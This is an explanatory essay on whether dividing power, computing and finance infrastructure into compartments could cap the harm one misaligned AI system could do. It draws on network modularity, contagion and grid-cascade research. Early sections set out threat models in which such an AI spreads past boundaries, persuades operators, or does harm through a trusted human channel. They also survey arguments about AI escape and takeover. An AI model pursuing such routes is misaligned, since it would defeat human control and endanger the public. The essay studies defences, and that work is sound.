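# Can compartmentalized infrastructure bound the damage one misaligned AI system could cause?

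## What it would mean to bound the damage

Compartmentalization means dividing a large system into separate parts so that trouble in one doesn't spread to the others. A ship's bulkheads divide the hull into watertight spaces. If a rock punctures one, that space floods, and the ship rides lower but stays afloat. Foresters clear firebreaks, strips of bare ground where a fire runs out of fuel before it reaches the trees on the other side. Engineers divide power grids and computer networks in similar ways, and regulators do the same to banks.

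Some writers on AI safety want to extend the practice to misaligned AI systems, which pursue aims their developers and operators did not intend. Society would arrange its electricity, computing, finance and other infrastructure so that any one such system could wreck only the part it operates in. The attraction is that nobody would need to know in advance which system will go wrong, or why. The obvious worry is that a capable AI system, unlike water or fire, might search for a way through the barriers.

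### Nodes, links and modules

A network consists of nodes, such as power stations, computers or banks, and the links between them, such as transmission lines, data connections or debts. A module is a group of nodes with many links among themselves and few to the rest. Modules can arise without a designer, as when colleagues mostly email each other. A compartment is a part of a system that someone has built to keep failures or intrusions inside it from spreading to the rest. Its boundary is whatever restricts that spread, such as a firewall, a circuit breaker, a legal limit on lending or a physical gap. Boundaries exist mainly to stop cascades, in which one failure causes others until the total damage far exceeds that of the first. For example, when a power line trips, its current shifts to neighbouring lines, which then overload.

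Network scientists measure how modular a network is with a quantity called modularity, written Q, which goes back to the physicists Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. Simply counting the links between groups will not do, because some groupings have few links between them by luck. Q is instead, as *Modularity and community structure in networks* puts it in words, the number of links inside groups minus the number to expect if the links fell at random, up to a constant. *Overlapping modularity at the critical point of k-clique percolation* (2013) gives a form that is convenient for working by hand:

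Q = sum over all modules of [ l/M − (d/2M)² ]

Here M is the number of links in the whole network, l is the number inside the module, and d is the sum of the degrees of the module's nodes, where a node's degree is its number of links. The first term is the share of all links that lie inside the module. The second is the share expected to lie there if the links were placed at random while every node kept its degree.

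Six computers wired as two triangles, with one cable joining a corner of each, have seven links. Each triangle contains three of them, and its computers' degrees add up to 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so it contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.18, to Q. The two triangles together give a Q of about 0.36. Treating all six computers as one module gives a Q of zero.

Newman and Girvan also had a method for finding the modules. It counts how many of the shortest paths between pairs of nodes run along each link, deletes the busiest link, then recounts and repeats. In the example, the cable carries nine shortest paths and no other link carries more than four, so the method cuts the cable first. A designer who wanted two compartments would put the firewall in the same place.

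But Q is a poor guide to safety. Modularity measures where most of the contact in a network takes place, and an intruder may need only one link to spread from one group to another. With the cable in place, an intruder in one triangle can reach all six computers. Removing the cable limits the intruder to three, but raises Q only from 0.36 to 0.5. Ten triangles in a ring, with a cable between each pair of neighbours, have a Q of 0.65, which is higher than the Q of two unconnected triangles, even though an intruder in the ring can reach all 30 computers.

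### Nearly decomposable systems

The general idea is older than network science. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1962) called systems "nearly decomposable" if their parts interact strongly within subsystems and weakly, but not negligibly, between them. Levin, in *The Architect of Complexity*, considers the paper one of the field's must-reads because it connects complexity, hierarchy, modularity and near-decomposability.

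According to Simon, each subsystem in such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only in an aggregate way. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls, good but imperfect walls between rooms, and flimsy partitions between the cubicles in each room. If temperatures vary widely across the building at first, then after several hours the cubicles within each room have evened out, while the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

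Simon's example of heat leaking between rooms supports compartments less over days than over the first few hours, which people who cite it tend to emphasize. For two rooms of equal size, the temperature gap shrinks in proportion to e^(−2εt), where t is time and ε is the rate at which heat leaks through the wall. Halving the leak doubles the time the rooms take to even out, but they end at the same temperature unless the leak is exactly zero. Heat also thins out as it spreads, whereas a program that copies itself onto a second machine loses nothing on the first.

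Simon's other well-known illustration is more favorable to compartments. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, each make watches of a thousand parts, and whenever the telephone rings, the unfinished assembly on the bench falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora builds stable blocks of ten parts, joins ten blocks into a larger block, and joins ten larger blocks into a watch. Simon estimated that if the chance of a call is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus takes about four thousand times as long per watch. (The exact figure is about two thousand, which doesn't affect the point.) When a call comes, Hora loses about five parts' work on average and never more than nine, while Tempus loses about a hundred on average and can lose 999.

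### Three claims about loss

Hora's small average loss and his small maximum loss are different benefits, and arguments for compartments often shift from one to the other. Expected loss is the average loss over possible events, weighted by probability. Worst-case loss is the largest loss any possible event can cause. A damage bound is a stated level that losses cannot exceed as long as stated assumptions hold, whatever event occurs, including events nobody thought of. This is stronger than a low figure for either expected or worst-case loss.

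Suppose a country has $100 billion of infrastructure and suffers at most one incident a year. It could divide the infrastructure into ten equal compartments and accept fairly frequent incidents, or it could connect everything and guard the perimeter so well that incidents are rare.

| Design | Yearly chance of an incident | Loss in an incident | Expected yearly loss | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
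| Ten compartments, perfect boundaries | 10% | $10 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| One connected system, strong perimeter | 1% | $100 billion | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Ten compartments whose boundaries all fail in 1 incident out of 1,000 | 10% | usually $10 billion, rarely $100 billion | $1.009 billion | $100 billion |

The ten perfect compartments and the connected system have the same expected loss, but the connected system can lose ten times as much. The last row matters more for AI. A one-in-a-thousand chance of joint failure adds less than 1% to the expected loss but raises the worst case back to $100 billion. For an insurer of ordinary accidents, that design is nearly as good as the perfect one. But it doesn't cap losses below the total, and the one-in-a-thousand figure means little against an opponent that can search for the flaw and exploit it.

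A change that cut the largest plausible loss from $100 billion to $60 billion would be a real gain, even without a guarantee that losses would stay below that figure. But both figures would depend on someone's list of plausible events, and a bound has to hold for events missing from the list too.

### The threat

The opponent is a single misaligned AI system that already has legitimate access to one part of the infrastructure. It might schedule maintenance for an electric utility or write code for a bank. It can plan over many steps, write and run software, and persuade people. Any copies it makes of itself that pursue the same aims count as the same system.

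AI systems already have the relevant software skills. Steffenson's *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, written for the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, cites a disclosure by the AI company Anthropic that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) takes its definition of loss of control from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher distinguishes adversarial cases, in which a system works to undermine human control, from accidental ones, such as many automated agents interacting too fast for anyone to intervene. He prescribes automatic circuit breakers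 for accidental cases because the trouble stops once the coupling between the parts is broken. An adversarial system adapts to whatever its opponents do, so a barrier that protects well against accidents can be weak against it.

### The argument in six premises

The case for a ceiling goes as follows.

1. The system starts in one compartment only.
2. Harm travels only through channels the designers know.
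3. The boundaries hold under attack.
4. Compartments do not fail together.
5. The worst loss inside one compartment is tolerable.
6. The division is affordable and creates no worse fragility.

Therefore the total loss cannot exceed the worst loss in one compartment, and society can bear that loss without unacceptable sacrifices. Premises 1 to 4 establish the limit on total loss, and premises 5 and 6 establish that the limit is worth having.

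The argument is valid, but it needs every premise. If the system starts in three compartments, the maximum damage triples, though it is still bounded unless the system starts nearly everywhere. The trend is not encouraging, because the most capable systems already run across many computers, with "no single plug to pull", as Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Running on many machines doesn't necessarily give a system access to many kinds of infrastructure, but it makes a single starting point harder to define and even harder to enforce.

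An unknown channel weakens the argument more than an extra starting point does, because the boundaries do nothing to block a route that nobody listed. That route may be a contractor's laptop, or an employee whom the system has persuaded to run a program. If an attack breaks a known boundary, the intruder gains the next compartment's resources, and the boundary after that may well be built the same way. Compartments that exchange no data can also fail together if they all run the same flawed software. Simon had to allow for a similar exception in his account of economies, where he found that industries looked nearly decomposable except that consumption had strong links to most of them.

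Premise 5 concerns what a single compartment contains, which barriers between compartments do not change. A very small compartment, such as a laboratory able to make a transmissible pathogen, may have an enormous worst case. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* uses the phrase "small kills all" for the tendency of technology to let fewer people cause ever greater destruction. As for premise 6, a division that costs too much will not be implemented, and one that leaves each part too small to cope with ordinary faults may cause more damage than it prevents. Steffenson adds that the operators most exposed to sabotage, in energy, water, transport, health care and finance, also have the strongest short-term reasons to stay connected.

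Someone who is 90% confident in each of the six premises, and treats them as independent, should be only about 53% confident that all six are true.

### Who makes the case, and who doubts it

Advocates of dispersal usually argue that a misaligned system with little power is not very dangerous, so society should avoid creating any position from which one system or person can reach everything, even if that means some inefficiency. The fullest version of this argument is in Duettmann's *Gaming the Future* (2024), which updates a book she wrote with Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson. Much of the protection they propose comes from checks and balances. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the earlier book, describes many AI systems and human institutions holding each other in check, roughly as the branches of the US government do. Unlike a bulkhead, this arrangement depends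 on the other players noticing and responding. The chapter acknowledges that it breaks down if one player grows so large that the rest of the world is not much bigger.

The book's chapter on computer security, *Uphold Voluntarism*, comes closer to the bounding argument. It argues that a strong enough force can break any physical wall, but that in software "perfect boundaries are cheap and plentiful". Programs are insecure because people open those boundaries to let programs cooperate, and allow far more access than is needed. On an ordinary computer, a routine that sorts a list runs with all of its user's permissions, so it could delete all of the user's files. The chapter's remedy is to give each program only the access its task requires, at every scale from single functions to whole machines. Its best evidence is seL4, a small operating-system core that has a computer-checked proof of security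 and that a team of professional attackers failed to breach.

This is a serious answer on premise 3, within limits stated in the chapter. The proof assumes trustworthy hardware, and people with legitimate permissions can be tricked. The chapter's argument for nesting boundaries is also about expected loss, which is the probability of each flaw times the damage it could do, added up across all flaws. Expected loss can become very small even if the worst case is just as bad as before.

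Steffenson asks for a ceiling on the damage. He wants engineers to identify the functions that must not fail and move their most catastrophic failure modes out of digital reach, so that the consequences "no matter how sophisticated the attack, remain bounded". A mechanical relief valve that opens at a set pressure, whatever the control software commands, would qualify. RAND's *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards* applies similar thinking to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Its hypothesis is that limits rooted in science and engineering make reliable safeguards feasible, though not perfect defence. Gruetzemacher builds on this work but has a more modest goal. He hopes to make it possible to regain control where it would otherwise be impossible, even at the expense of extreme losses, which he does not quantify. His most severe class of response includes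 shutting down power and production and accepting catastrophic collateral damage.

Skeptics think a much more capable system would get through the barriers, or would not need to. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that an attack by AI systems could succeed against the whole world's forces, in which case internal barriers would matter little. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* concludes only that nobody can yet tell whether defensive AI would beat offensive AI, so a world of many rival systems might still face an existential threat. Even sympathetic readers have reservations about the RAND programme, as the title of one commentary, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, suggests. Human attackers have already found ways around air gaps (physical separation from other networks) and shielded rooms, and AI could improve faster than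 infrastructure can be rebuilt.

*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book on AI and extinction, states the doubt most clearly. It grants that developers could isolate an AI system completely by burying its computers in concrete, but says the result would be "safe but useless". Any channel that lets the system do good also lets it do harm. Suppose the system may talk to only one person, Alice, who carries out its instructions for building a new technology that no human could have designed. Alice cannot check what she is building, so the system could do harm through her without manipulating her or breaching any boundary.

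This argument is strong against premise 2 when nobody can evaluate the useful output, but much weaker when the output is narrow. A system that is only allowed to set the temperature of an office building can misuse that channel too, and the damage is limited to poor heating. So it might be possible to put a ceiling on the damage from much routine automation, but not from the uses developers want most, such as curing cancer or inventing new technology.

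## How modules contain things that spread by contact

Compartments are most likely to contain harm that spreads between neighbours, such as an infection, a computer worm, or the collapse of an animal population that depletes the habitats around it. Sales-Pardo (2017) recounts in a *Science* commentary that ecologists began to suspect in the 1970s that modular systems limit this kind of spread, but had no experimental evidence for four decades. The arithmetic behind their suspicion is simple, and it also identifies the conditions under which modules stop helping.

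### From one module to the next

In simple contagion, each infected neighbour has an independent chance β of infecting a node in each time step, so a node with n infected neighbours becomes infected with probability 1 − (1 − β)^n. When β is 10%, one infected neighbour means a 10% risk per step, and ten mean a 65% risk. Inside a module, n rises fast because a node's neighbours are mostly linked to each other, and most of the module is infected within a few steps. The spread then stalls because nearly every link from an infected node leads to another infected node. The infection can grow further only through the few links that leave the module.

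Epidemiologists measure growth with the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone else is still susceptible. The same measure works one level up, with modules in place of people. Let R be the average number of other modules that one infected module infects:

R = nodes in the module × share infected × outside links per node × chance that an outside link transmits

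Suppose each module has 100 nodes, an infection that enters a module reaches 80% of them, and each node has one outside link that transmits the infection with probability 0.01. An infected module then infects an average of R = 100 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.8 others. Those infect 0.64 more on average, and so on, so the expected total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 modules, or 400 infected nodes. This total is almost the same whether the network has a thousand modules or a million.

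| Chance that an outside link transmits | R | Expected number of modules infected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 5 |
| 1.2% | 0.96 | 25 |
| 1.25% or more | 1 or more | no ceiling short of the whole network |

Once R reaches 1, each generation of infected modules is on average at least as large as the last, so their total size has no limit. At a transmission chance of 2%, for example, R is 1.6. About a third of outbreaks then die out early by luck, and the rest reach nearly two-thirds of all modules, however many modules the system has.

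A designer aiming for the second row of the table has little room for error. If the true transmission chance is 1.2% instead of 1%, the expected damage is five times as large, and at 1.25% it no longer has an upper limit.

Keeping R safely below 1 makes the expected loss low but does not bound the damage. With R at 0.8, about 45% of outbreaks never leave the first module, but roughly one in a hundred infects more than 50. The average outbreak still infects only five modules because large outbreaks are rare. Ruling them out would require the chance of transmission to be exactly zero.

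The 1% also has to cover the whole period in which a node can infect others. Suppose each outside link has a 1% chance of transmitting per day. R is 0.8 if operators clean every infected machine within a day, and 1.6 if they take two days. If they never clean the machines, every outside link eventually transmits. Gaiarsa and Guimarães (2019) modelled this last case in *Interaction strength promotes robustness against cascading effects in mutualistic networks*, using 18 real networks of plants and the animals that pollinate them or disperse their seeds. A disturbed species in their model never recovers, so every simulation ended with the whole network affected. Greater modularity only delayed this outcome. Containment therefore depends as much on quick cleanup as on the number of links through a compartment's boundary.

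The formula also treats all modules alike. *Mesoscale community organization governs epidemic onset and spread in metapopulations* (2025) shows mathematically that communities with more internal links than average are the dominant drivers of an epidemic. So a network whose average module looks safe may still contain a few densely linked modules that keep an outbreak going.

### Springtails and seaweed

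The first experimental test used springtails, tiny soil arthropods. Hundreds of them lived in small connected habitats and moved freely between them. The conference abstract *Networks on the workbench* (Gilarranz, Rayfield and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team removed most of the animals from one habitat and tracked the numbers in the others with image recognition. Habitats in other modules tend to be farther from the disturbance, so the team separated the effect of modules from the effect of distance by comparing habitats the same number of steps away. Those in the disturbed module had fewer animals than those outside it.

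The full results appeared three years later in *Effects of network modularity on the spread of perturbation impact in experimental metapopulations*. Gilarranz and colleagues (2017) found that in highly modular networks the loss stayed within the module where it began. More modular networks also held smaller populations when nothing disturbed them, a small example of the general drawback of dividing a system. A single small disturbance was enough to offset that disadvantage. The evidence for this drawback comes from the team's simulations, not from the animals. In the 2014 abstract, the same researchers had compared networks of equal size and found no trend in population with modularity.

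It is less clear how far the result carries over to other systems. In *The three regimes of spatial recovery*, Zelnik, Arnoldi and Loreau (2019) argue that a local loss spreads the way it did among the springtails only if animals move between habitats faster than local populations regrow. Their model has three regimes, and which one applies depends mainly on the system's effective size, which is its length times the square root of the ratio of the local growth rate to the dispersal rate.

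- When the effective size is large, each place recovers alone and its neighbours barely notice.
- At intermediate sizes, undisturbed areas repopulate the damaged one.
- Below an effective size of about 10, the loss spreads through the whole system before recovery gets under way.

Modules protect the rest of the system in the last of these regimes. At intermediate sizes, the links repair the damage, so cutting them does harm. Electric utilities similarly borrow repair crews and spare transformers from their neighbours after a storm.

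The springtails could also leave a habitat only through the tubes the experimenters had built. *Beyond network-based approaches* starts from the hypothesis that such tubes exaggerate how well animals colonize new habitat, because the tubes channel them and fewer die on the way. For infrastructure, the tubes if anything exaggerate how well compartments contain harm, because they make premise 2, that harm travels only through known channels, true by design.

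A later springtail study, *Spread of networked populations is determined by the interplay between dispersal behavior and habitat configuration*, suggests a better measure than modularity for predicting spread. The study compared regular lattices with networks that had 20% or all of their links rewired at random. Algebraic connectivity predicted the spread in both the experiment and a model, although how the animals moved also mattered. This measure is calculated from the matrix of a network's links and is low when a few cuts would split the network. It is 0.44 for the earlier example of two triangles joined by a cable, and 1 for six computers in a ring. Unlike Q, it drops to exactly zero when removing the cable disconnects the triangles.

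The best field evidence comes from seaweed. In *Modularity buffers the spread of spatial perturbations in macroalgal networks*, Mintrone, Rindi and colleagues (2025) worked on rocky shores where a canopy of large seaweed competes with turf, a low mat of smaller algae. They laid out three networks of three modules each and joined the plots with corridors of thinned canopy that turf could spread through. Then they cleared four plots in one module of each network and waited for turf to take over. The turf spread mainly to the untouched plots in the same module.

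According to FMRead's report on the seaweed paper, the networks were on the Italian island of Capraia, and each module had five plots 30 centimetres square. The team cleared plots in 2018 and returned every summer from 2019 to 2023. Turf covered about 30% of the cleared plots after a year and about 70% in later years. Corridors leading out of cleared plots also had much more turf than corridors between untouched ones, so the turf was spreading along the corridors rather than arriving by sea.

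This is good evidence that turf stays mostly local in a modular network, but weaker evidence that modularity is the reason. All three field networks were modular, so the researchers had to use a model to compare them with other layouts. In the model, the disturbance affected 30% to 60% more area in random networks than in modular ones. The field experiment also left only one untouched plot in each network's central module, because the other four were cleared. Theory predicts that protection grows with distance from the disturbance, but the measurements showed no such increase. The researchers attribute this to waves and other disturbances at the edges of the networks.

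### Disease in animal societies

Turf and springtails move slowly between plots. Diseases can be much more contagious, and the evidence that modules contain them is mixed. An early comparison of 19 primate species, *Community structure and the spread of infectious disease in primate social networks* (Nunn and Griffin, 2012), found that those with more modular groups had fewer kinds of socially transmitted parasites.

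Sah, Leu and colleagues (2017), in *Unraveling the disease consequences and mechanisms of modular structure in animal social networks*, studied a much wider range of animals, using recorded social networks of 43 species from insects to mammals. They identified what made some networks more modular than others and built a model to simulate outbreaks. Modular structure had little effect on disease over most of its range. Above a high threshold, outbreaks were smaller but lasted longer. This required both many subgroups and animals that kept almost entirely to their own. Of the belief that communities protect their members, Bansal, one of the researchers, said "Our study rejects that hypothesis" in Georgetown University's *New Animal Infectious Disease Modeling Study Has Implications for Humans*.

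The between-module reproduction number, R, explains why a threshold is likely. Suppose the infection in the earlier example has a 10% chance of transmitting across an outside link, so that R is 8. Removing half of the outside links, a drastic division by most standards, lowers R to 4, and a typical outbreak still reaches about 98% of the modules. The designer would have to remove seven-eighths of the links before the total number of infected modules began to look limited, and after that each further cut would help a great deal. Moderate segmentation may therefore give a network almost no protection against a very contagious threat.

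Bansal advises stopping spillover between communities when a population is only loosely divided, and concentrating on transmission inside the affected communities when it is sharply divided. For an outbreak at a college, for example, she recommends focusing control on the residence halls that reported it, while for one in the surrounding town she recommends restricting travel out of the affected neighbourhoods.

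*Fragmented social networks promote complex behavioural contagions over infectious disease spread* (Wijayatilake, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far. They simulated disease on 580 networks from 65 species, ran each simulation 50 times, and recorded how long the infection took to reach 75% of the animals. Modularity slowed disease only when the network had many communities. With few communities it made no difference, and at the average number of communities, disease spread faster in the more modular networks. Community structure, network size, density and the kind of contagion together explained only about 14% of the variation in spreading time.

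Infected animals never recover in these simulations, so the results show how modules affect the speed of an outbreak but not its final size. The networks are also small, with a median of 31 animals and three communities, and an engineer could divide a computer network far more finely.

*Modularity promotes epidemic recurrence* (2016) reports that highly contagious diseases that would otherwise die out quickly can persist indefinitely if the network has the right amount of modularity. A disease that infects everybody at once soon runs out of hosts, but one that is still spreading through distant modules can return to the first when its members have become susceptible again. Similarly, if a team cleans a computer network one segment at a time, an intruder in another segment can reinfect the segments already cleaned. Compartments then reduce the damage at any one moment but could increase the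 total over a year.

### When several neighbours must fail first

In threshold contagion, a node fails only after a certain share of its neighbours have failed. For example, a bank can usually absorb the default of one borrower but not of half its borrowers, and a control room that acts on the majority of its sensors ignores a single false reading. One stray link between modules can't spread this kind of failure, so modules should seemingly be even more effective at containing it. However, the same threshold makes clusters inside a module more dangerous.

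Nematzadeh, Ferrara and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Network Modularity for Information Diffusion*, simulated the spread of ideas on networks of 131,056 nodes in two equal communities, A and B. Each node had 20 neighbours on average and switched on permanently once more than 40% of them were on. The same rule applies to failures. The researchers began by switching on 17% of all nodes, all of them in A, or 34% of that community. They then varied μ, the share of links that cross between A and B, which stop being separate communities at μ = 0.5.

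With a threshold of 40%, a typical node needs more than eight active neighbours. Without any division, a node in A has about ten neighbours in A, of which 3.4 are active at the start. That is far too few, so the spread dies out in A, where it began. With very few crossing links, the same node has close to 20 neighbours in A, and nearly seven are active at the start. Many nodes have more than eight by chance, so they become active and push their neighbours over the threshold until all of A is active. But nodes in B then have too few links to A to become active themselves.

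Between the extremes, activity spreads through both communities. A has enough internal links for activity to spread within it, and enough links to B to carry the activity there. The network was most vulnerable at μ of about 0.22, where the fewest initially active nodes were needed to activate all of it. At that value, a node in B typically has only four or five neighbours in A, so most nodes in B stay inactive at first. The few with more than eight become active, which helps their neighbours in B reach their own thresholds.

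The result is fairly robust. Nematzadeh and colleagues found the same pattern with more communities, other thresholds and less regular networks, and Nematzadeh (2018) extended it to starting points scattered over many communities. *Network Modularity Controls the Speed of Information Diffusion* (2019) reports that speed also peaks at an intermediate modularity, and that the peak moves with the number of nodes active at the start. In real animal networks the effect is weaker. Wijayatilake and colleagues tuned a contagion of this kind and the disease to spread equally fast on random networks, then simulated both on the animal networks. Division into many communities didn't slow this contagion, and often sped it up, but the differences were smaller than expected from theory.

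The two kinds of contagion call for opposite remedies. To contain a worm, each machine should have as few links as possible outside its own module, but a node is often safer from threshold failures if it depends on neighbours in many different modules, because it then keeps most of its support when one module fails. For example, a control room that takes a majority vote of sensors is safer if the sensors belong to different compartments, but each of those connections is also a path for the worm. Mixing stops helping if enough nodes fail at the start, because the whole undivided network then fails, and only a division with very few crossing links would have saved half of it.

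A misaligned AI system that runs an entire compartment could plausibly start with a third of its nodes, as in the simulation. A natural failure would rarely start that way.

### Modules that stop working while the network stays connected

So far, damage has meant the number of infected or failed nodes. But society also loses the services that groups of nodes provide together, and a group can stop providing its service well before its last node fails. In *Robustness and modular structure in networks*, Bagrow, Lehmann and Ahn (2015) calculated how much these two kinds of damage can differ. In their model, each node belongs to several modules, as a manager may belong to several teams, and two modules are coupled if they share a node. Nodes fail at random, and a module stops working when too few of its nodes remain.

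In their simplest example, every module has three nodes and needs all three, and every node belongs to three modules. A share p of the nodes survives. We can test whether the surviving nodes still form one large connected network by following the links outwards. Each newly reached node belongs to two further modules, each with two other nodes. That gives four possible next nodes, each of which survives with probability p. The chain continues if 4p is greater than 1, so the network holds together until three-quarters of its nodes have failed.

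The chain is more fragile for working modules. A newly reached module has two further nodes, each of which belongs to two other modules, so there are four possible next modules. Each of those works only if both of its other nodes have survived, which has probability p². The chain keeps going if 4p² is greater than 1, so the working modules stop forming a large connected network once half of the nodes have failed. Between the two thresholds, an operator who checks only whether machines can reach each other would see a largely connected network, even though the modules no longer work together. With half of the nodes gone, only one module in eight still works, and even when 80% of the nodes survive, barely half of the modules do.

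Requiring every node to survive is extreme, and the gap narrows as modules tolerate more losses. But the gap didn't disappear when Bagrow and colleagues thinned out the links inside modules, changed the rule for when a module fails, or made well-connected nodes more likely to fail. They also found it in four real networks: a cell's metabolism, interactions between proteins, links between web pages, and activity in a human brain. Some measures that keep nodes connected made the modules more fragile. Extra links between modules, for instance, hold the network together but don't help a module keep working.

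In the example with 100-node modules, an outbreak infects 400 nodes on average. If a module can't do its job with only 20 of its 100 nodes healthy, five modules lose all their output. Modules that share nodes with those five may also stop, even if the infection never spreads to the rest of their nodes. For example, if a power company and a water company have separate networks but share a control centre, an infection confined to that centre can stop both.

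## Power grids and other networks where cutting links can make failures worse

In the contagion models above, cutting every link to a failing module keeps the rest of the network safe. Power grids are different because customers keep drawing electricity after a line fails, and a grid with few links to its neighbours has fewer ways to supply them. Cutting a link between two grids can stop a failure from spreading across it, but it also stops the grids from using that link to supply each other.

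### Where the load goes

When a link in a flow network, such as a power grid or a system of water mains, stops carrying its load, that load shifts to other links at once. Electricity divides among all parallel paths according to their impedance (roughly, their resistance to alternating current), so operators can't simply pick a route for it. As a result, the next component to fail may be hundreds of miles from the last. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, point out that this often happened in the 1996 blackout of the western United States. A barrier around the first failure would have missed many of the later ones.

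Suppose a city uses 90 megawatts (MW) of power, which reaches it over three lines of equal impedance. Lines A and C can each carry 50 MW, and line B can carry 40. A tie line, which connects two separate grids, runs to a neighbouring city and normally carries no power.

| Event | Line A (limit 50) | Line B (limit 40) | Line C (limit 50) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 30 | 30 | 30 | No overload |
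| A fails, no tie line | 0 | 45 | 45 | B trips, C has to carry 90 and trips too |
| A fails, tie line brings in 20 MW | 0 | 35 | 35 | No overload |
| Neighbour draws 40 MW through the tie line | 43 | 43 | 43 | B trips, A and C have to carry 65 each and trip |

A city that draws 90 MW through lines A, B and C can lose power when only A fails. B can carry 40 MW and C can carry 50 MW, which is just enough, but the current splits equally between them. B is overloaded and trips, C can't carry the full load alone, and the city goes dark. A tie line to a neighboring grid prevents this. Texas had few such links in 2021, when it needed to import power during a winter storm. But the tie line also lets a shortage in the neighboring grid black out the city even when the city's own equipment is working.

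The ideal boundary would let the 20 MW in and stop the 40 MW from going out. A circuit breaker on the tie line can do that if it opens before line B trips.

### Networks that need each other

The most pessimistic of the main models describes networks that can't work without each other. Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) represents this with two random networks in which every node depends on one partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the giant component, the one cluster that holds a sizeable share of its network.

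When some power stations fail at random, the computers that depend on them fail too. Losing those computers breaks the communication network into pieces, and the computers in the small pieces stop working. The power stations that depend on those computers then stop, which breaks up the grid further. This cycle continues until a stable core remains or both networks have failed completely.

Let *a* be the average number of links a node has within its own network, and *p* the share of nodes that survive the initial failure. The share P that still works at the end satisfies

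P = p(1 − e^(−aP))²

The expression in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one working neighbour. It is squared because the node and its partner each need one. For a single network, the formula is the same without the square.

The square makes the interdependent pair much more fragile than a single network. With four links per node, a single network's giant component shrinks gradually and disappears only when 75% of the nodes have failed. The pair collapses abruptly at about 39%. If 38% of the nodes fail at the start, the cascade stops with about 37% of all nodes still working, but if 39% fail, essentially none are left. Highly connected hubs help a single network survive random failures, but they make the pair more fragile because a hub may depend on a partner with very few links.

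### Grids that share load

Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) modelled load in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* and reached a more favourable view of links. Grains of sand represent load and land on nodes at random. When a node holds as many grains as it has links, it topples and sends one grain along each link, which may topple its neighbours. About 1% of grains disappear on the way, so load doesn't build up forever. Most cascades are small, but a few topple nearly every node.

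They simulated two networks of 2,000 nodes each. Every node had three links within its own network and a set probability of having one link to the other. Raising that probability from 0.001 to 0.075, or from about two connections between the networks to about 150, lowered the chance that a cascade would topple more than half of a given network by about 70%. Above 0.075, the chance rose again.

A few connections help because the neighbouring network usually absorbs the load it receives. With too many, load returns more easily and cascades that start in the neighbour spread across. Each new connection also raises the capacity of the nodes at its ends, so the system holds more load and large cascades can grow larger. Moving existing links instead of adding new ones separates these effects. When links were moved, the largest system-wide cascades hardly grew, so the extra load caused most of the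 growth seen when links were added.

A target of 0.075 is sensible for the owner of one grid, but less clearly so for society. Two unconnected grids can't fail in the same cascade, so the worst case is the loss of one, but each suffers large cascades more often. With 150 connections, each grid has fewer large cascades, but both can fail together. *Cascades in interdependent flow networks* (2015) describes a related model in which, under some conditions, two coupled systems break down at the same critical load. Under other conditions, one collapses first and causes more failures in the other, which survives until the load rises further.

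The owners of two networks may disagree about how connected the networks should be. When Brummitt and colleagues gave one network three internal links per node and the other four, the best level of interconnection, p, was about 0.05 for the first and 0.3 for the second. An owner who mainly wants to avoid small cascades would do best with no connections between the networks, but would then face more large cascades.

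The sandpile model leaves out the physics that makes failures jump, since load moves only to neighbouring nodes. The team also ran the model on the layouts of two real grids in the southeastern United States, with 439 and 504 nodes and eight connections between them. Increasing the number of connections from zero to eight and then to 16 made large cascades in an individual grid less severe, so in the model, at least, the real grids probably had fewer connections than the optimum.

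### What changes with more realistic physics

Korkali and colleagues tested how much such results depend on their simplifying assumptions. They simulated the Polish grid, with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 lines, and used a linear approximation of the physical laws to calculate how power redistributes. They added a communication network, a copy of the grid with 10% of its links rewired, and varied the share of grid nodes connected to it. Once per simulated minute, a control centre gathered readings through this network and calculated the smallest cuts in demand and generation that would relieve the overloaded lines.

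They then removed 5% of the grid's nodes at random and recorded how often at least half of the system survived. They did this for three kinds of coupling:

- In the "Vulnerable" version, a communication failure immediately shuts down the generation and demand at the same location. More coupling made the grid less robust.
- In the "Ideal" version, communication nodes have perfect backup power. More coupling always helped.
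- In the "Intermediate" version, a location that has lost half of its demand has a 50% chance of losing its communication node too. More coupling still always helped, though by less.

When they ran the model of Buldyrev and colleagues on the same pair of networks, more coupling always hurt.

| Model | What happens when a partner or neighbour fails | What connections between the networks do | Best amount of connection |
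|---|---|---|---|
| Buldyrev and colleagues | The partner stops at once | Spread failure | None |
| Brummitt and colleagues | Load moves to neighbours | Absorb load, bring it in and add to it | A little, to avoid large cascades in one network |
| Korkali and colleagues, Vulnerable | The grid node stops at once | Allow control and spread failure | None |
| Korkali and colleagues, Ideal and Intermediate | The grid node keeps running without remote control | Allow control | As much as possible |

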